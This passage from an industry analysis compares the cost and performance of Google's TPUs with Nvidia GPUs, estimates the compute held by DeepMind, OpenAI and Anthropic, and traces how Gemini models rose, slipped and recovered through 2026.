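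The price, at least, has some support from Broadcom. Its finance chief said the company had closed a first $35 billion of financing in June for a 1-gigawatt Anthropic project, Millward reported.

### Compute in 2026

Google is short of compute while it makes these sales. On the October call, Sundar Pichai said that use of the new Gemini 4 Argon model grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3, despite limited compute. Google was working to bring more capacity online for its cloud customers, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Alphabet expected to use more of other companies' compute in the fourth quarter, which would somewhat reduce Google Cloud's profit margin.

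One of those companies is SpaceX, which Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI takes these to be Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is around $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than three times what Epoch assumed Meta was paying at the end of 2025. Rental prices have risen since then, but a company with chips to spare would have little reason to pay so much. If DeepMind gets all of these GPUs, they would add 18 percent to the compute it had at the end of 2025.

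OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing quickly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's compute would cost $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, as Epoch AI noted. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 and an expansion of Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic together added about 480,000 H100-equivalents. With those two additions alone, Anthropic would have had more compute by mid-2026 than DeepMind had at the end of 2025.

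OpenAI and Anthropic are also beginning to acquire their own chips. In September, Broadcom's Hock Tan told investors that the two companies were becoming hyperscalers "in their own right" and would run their own data centres, according to Millward. Broadcom and its financial partners planned more than 20 gigawatts for them by the end of 2028. Given Tan's doubts about how quickly customers install chips, this plan is weaker evidence than capacity already running.

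Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to roughly quadruple in 2026, based partly on outside forecasts that each would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents. If DeepMind had 46 percent of Google's computing power, Google would need 15 million H100-equivalents running for DeepMind to match OpenAI, three times what Google owned a year earlier.

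Google is unlikely to reach that level, even with TPU shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. Suppose shipments were half that in each of the first two quarters and doubled again in the fourth, and Google kept 80 percent of the year's total. Its fleet would then reach about 11 million before counting new GPUs, and many of the latest chips would not yet be installed. OpenAI probably has more compute than DeepMind now, and by a wider margin than at the end of 2025, unless Google has given DeepMind a much larger share or bought far more GPUs than before.

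## Whether TPUs are cheaper, and whether more compute produced better models

Google saves money on TPUs because it pays less in supplier profit than buyers of Nvidia's chips do, and because it links its chips through a cheaper network.

Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 75 percent, so it charges about $4,000 for something that costs $1,000 to make. At Broadcom's margin, the price would be $2,500. Nvidia also earns its margin on the rest of the system, including processors, switches, network cards and cables.

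The network is designed like the TPUv4's, with optical switches joining blocks of 64 chips. Each block fills one rack, and copper links connect the chips inside it. The switches use mirrors to send light from one fibre to another without converting it into an electrical signal. Google can now join 144 racks into a pod of 9,216 chips, more than twice the size of a TPUv4 pod. Nvidia's fastest links join at most 72 GPUs.

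A large pod lets Google spread one model over thousands of chips without using a slower network. But data going to a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Few jobs need a whole pod. In late 2025 Google offered blocks of up to 2,048 chips. Blocks above about 8,000 chips bring little benefit because they are too likely to contain a broken part.

### The cost of a unit of compute

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that a TPUv7 cost Google about 44 percent less to own and run than a GB200. They estimated that a customer renting from Google would save up to about 30 percent, based on the $1.60 an hour they believed Anthropic was paying.

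A TPUv7 is slightly slower than a GB200 on paper, so the saving per unit of computing power is smaller. Setting the hourly cost of a GB200 at 100 gives:

| Chip | Hourly cost | H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 100 | 2.5 | 40 |
| TPUv7, owned by Google | 56 | 2.3 | 24 |
| TPUv7, rented from Google | 70 | 2.3 | 30 |

Google therefore pays about 39 percent less for the same peak computing power, and a customer on Anthropic's terms pays about 24 percent less.

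Patel and colleagues thought the real saving was larger. Nvidia calculates its advertised speeds from the highest clock rate a chip can reach, even if the chip cannot sustain it. In tests meant to push chips as hard as possible, Nvidia's Blackwells reached 70 to 80 percent of the advertised speed. A rule of thumb for ordinary training is 30 percent. Patel and colleagues suggested that Google might reach 40 percent on TPUs, which would make useful computation 62 percent cheaper than on the GB300, a newer and more expensive version of the GB200. But the 40 percent was a guess about what good engineers could achieve. If both chips ran at 30 percent, computation on TPUs would be about 50 percent cheaper by the same cost estimates.

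By contrast, another test that month, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, found that the older TPUv6e delivered only a fifth as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GPUs when running models for users. Patel and colleagues objected that the test relied on vLLM, a free program for running models, whose TPU version was only a couple of months old. The test also used Google's list price of $2.70 an hour, which they said no major customer paid. These are good objections in Google's case, since it has its own software and doesn't pay list prices, but they are weaker for a small company that would use vLLM and has little bargaining power.

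TPUs may also have made Nvidia's chips cheaper for Google's rivals. Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia fleet before using any TPUs, because Nvidia chose to invest in its customers rather than cut prices. If that discount applied to the full cost of ownership, Google's cost advantage over OpenAI would shrink from 39 percent to about 13 percent. But OpenAI also has to cover its cloud providers' profits, which widens the gap again.

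### The September 2026 tests

SemiAnalysis published its first measurements of the TPUv7 in September 2026. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the chip with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B. All the chips used 8-bit arithmetic. Each request had about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 1,000 of output.

The headline result, that the TPUv7 delivered up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than the B200, came from a setting in which each chip served many users at once, with each user receiving 20 tokens a second. The TPUv7 processed 9,364 tokens a second in that setting, against 8,903 for the B200, a lead of only 5 percent. The rest of the advantage came from SemiAnalysis's assumption that the B200 cost about 43 percent more per hour. At Google's own estimated cost of $1.03 an hour, the TPUv7's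 advantage rose to 77 percent.

At other settings the gap was smaller. These are the costs per million tokens:

| Setting | TPUv7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| 20-second median response | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

When the median response took around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper. In the 50 percent case, answers also took longer to begin on the TPU, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 3.75 on the B200.

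The choice of model and settings probably favoured Google. Google had chosen Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new TPU software, and engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for it. Nvidia's chips can also use 4-bit arithmetic, which the TPUv7 does not support in hardware. Ibarra and colleagues said Nvidia kept its lead when using 4-bit arithmetic, though with some loss of quality.

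Nvidia's strongest system, the GB300 NVL72, also did better than the B200. This rack of 72 linked GPUs delivered about 30 percent more performance per dollar than the TPUv7 at mid-range response times. It used separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, a technique that Google's software for outside customers did not yet fully support. Google has used this technique for Gemini for years, so the test may understate how well TPUs run Google's own models.

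### Nvidia's reply and the limits of TPUs

On 25 November 2025, Nvidia wrote on X that it was "delighted by Google's success" but remained "a generation ahead of the industry". It called its chips the only platform that runs every AI model. The post followed a report that Meta was considering TPUs, which had sent Nvidia's shares down more than 2.5 percent (Nusca 2025, *Nvidia*). Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia also said its chips were more versatile than ASICs, which are chips designed for a narrower purpose.

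Nvidia's claim to be a generation ahead is partly right. According to SemiAnalysis, the TPUv7 was about 10 percent behind the GB200 in peak speed and reached general availability a year after Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Nvidia did not mention cost in its statement, and a chip that comes out a year later can still be cheaper to use.

Nvidia's claim about flexibility is stronger. The TPUv7 multiplies numbers in blocks 256 wide and fills any unused space with zeros. Some models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, have attention layers (the parts that relate each token to the others) only 64 wide, so the main calculations in those layers can use at most a quarter of the block. Nvidia's GPUs work in smaller blocks and waste much less space.

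Patel similarly said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that TPUs "suck at running DeepSeek" because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, designs its models for other chips. He called TPUs excellent for other models and refused to say whether TPUs or GPUs were better overall. He said TPUs could be a terrible choice for OpenAI's models, and GPUs for training Google's or Anthropic's. He added that Anthropic trains mostly on TPUs but uses other chips for most of its inference.

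This matters less to Google than to its customers, because Google can design Gemini and the TPU together. Patel said in December 2025 that only about ten outside customers were sophisticated enough to use TPUs, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025). That estimate now looks too low, because Google Cloud counted more than 100 significant TPU customers by October 2026.

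In the same interview, Patel expected Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, to be substantially better than the TPUv8. Google was developing part of the TPUv8 with MediaTek, which charges less than Broadcom but has less networking experience. Patel thought this raised the risk of delays. By September 2026 his firm was more optimistic. Ibarra and colleagues expected the TPUv8i, the version for inference, to compete with Rubin because it supports 4-bit arithmetic and has a faster network, but they had not yet tested it.

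### The shortage of TPUs

Cheaper chips help Google only if it can get enough of them. Patel said in March 2026 that TPUs were "just better" for Google to deploy, but that it also bought GPUs because TSMC could not make enough TPUs. Four months earlier, SemiAnalysis had named power as Google's main bottleneck because Google could take up to three years to sign a contract with a new data-centre supplier. Either the main bottleneck changed within those four months or one of the accounts was incomplete.

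Patel says Nvidia got ahead at TSMC partly because it could not cancel its early orders, and partly because some Google and Amazon chips were delayed. The podcast's host cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that by 2027 Nvidia would have around 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre chip capacity, which TPUv7s also need. TSMC also prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors, because it considers their demand steadier.

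The shortage reduces Google's average saving. About a quarter of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025 came from GPUs. If it bought new chips in that proportion, a 39 percent saving on the TPUs would lower the total cost by about 29 percent. Google would want some of those GPUs anyway, since many cloud customers ask for them.

### The 2023 training forecast

Patel expected Google's cheaper and larger fleet to produce better models. He and Nishball had forecast that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pre-training compute (the computation used in the first and largest stage of training) by the end of 2023, and twenty times by the end of 2024.

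Google did not disclose how much computation it used to train its first Gemini models, so the forecast is hard to check. The first half of the forecast looks optimistic given the chip deliveries. By Epoch AI's count, the larger TPUv5s that Google received in 2023 were equivalent to only about 7,000 H100s, so Google would have had to rely heavily on older TPUv4s to reach five times GPT-4's training computation.

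The forecast for 2024 is more plausible as a claim about how much hardware Google had. The larger TPUv5s that Google received that year were equivalent to roughly 240,000 H100s. That was more than twice the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, but Google may not have put all the chips into a single training run.

Patel and Nishball's own report began with an example of Google failing to use its advantage. Training Google's chatbot Meena took more than 14 times as much computation as training OpenAI's GPT-2. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which took more than 4,000 times as much as Meena. Noam Shazeer, a researcher at Google, had predicted in an internal memo that language models would dominate the world's computing, but most of the company's decision-makers ignored it.

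### Gemini 3 and the August 2026 verdict

In November 2025, Gemini 3 seemed to confirm Patel's view. Google had trained it entirely on TPUs, and Patel and colleagues ranked it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the two best models. They said Gemini 3 proved the TPU's quality and Google's broader infrastructure advantage.

It was good evidence that TPUs can train a leading model, but much weaker evidence that the lab with the most compute builds the best models. At the end of 2025, DeepMind probably had slightly less compute than OpenAI, and Anthropic had about a quarter less than DeepMind. Yet OpenAI had the most trouble using its compute. Patel and colleagues said it had not widely released a new model from a successful full-scale pre-training run since May 2024.

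By the following summer SemiAnalysis had turned against Gemini. On 7 August 2026, Kan and colleagues, including Patel, wrote that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They ranked Gemini eighth or ninth among the leading models. They considered Gemini 3.5 Flash a flop and said Google had quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Kan and colleagues gave three reasons. Many of DeepMind's best researchers had left, especially in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The lab had received too little of Google's compute. And Google's managers lacked the conviction to buy compute ahead of demand and keep it for research. As an example of this caution, they said DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google would not release it for fear of disrupting its main business.

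Fortune confirmed the departures. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Jeff Dean, who had started the TPU programme, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found the research company Discovery Loop. Shazeer had already gone to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Nolan described Gemini 3.5 Pro as months late but did not say that Google had cancelled it.

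### Gemini 4's results

The prediction failed within twelve weeks. On 30 September, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, at first only to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It scored 53 on a broad index of model ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

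Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on 28 October with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led on four of the index's nine tests, but not on coding or office work. Martindale (2026) noted in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that it was narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Google soon lost the lead. By 18 November its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third with 61 points, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That was still well above what Kan and colleagues had expected, since they had thought it likely that both Meta and SpaceXAI would overtake Gemini by the end of the year. Neither had done so on Artificial Analysis' index.

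The number of chips Google owned does not explain this fall and recovery. Its fleet was growing while Gemini slipped, and Gemini 4 reached first place while Google was selling TPUs to Anthropic and renting GPUs from SpaceX. Better use of the chips could explain more of it. Patel had said in the Sequoia interview that Google had designed Gemini 3 for the TPUv6e and was designing the next Gemini for the TPUv7.

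Gemini 4's prices fit the claim that TPUs are cheap to run, though Google may be accepting low profits to win customers. Neon scored about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of coding tasks, but it cost $6.86 a task, compared with $12.61 for Opus and $15.47 for Fable. Argon had been less economical, using more than twice as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra to reach the same overall score and costing about 20 percent more per task without its launch discount.

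The departures may still hurt Google later. Gemini 4 was already in development when the leadership changed, and Hassabis praised its progress in his August note to staff. The first models that Kavukcuoglu's team plans and trains without Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer will be a better test of what Google lost.
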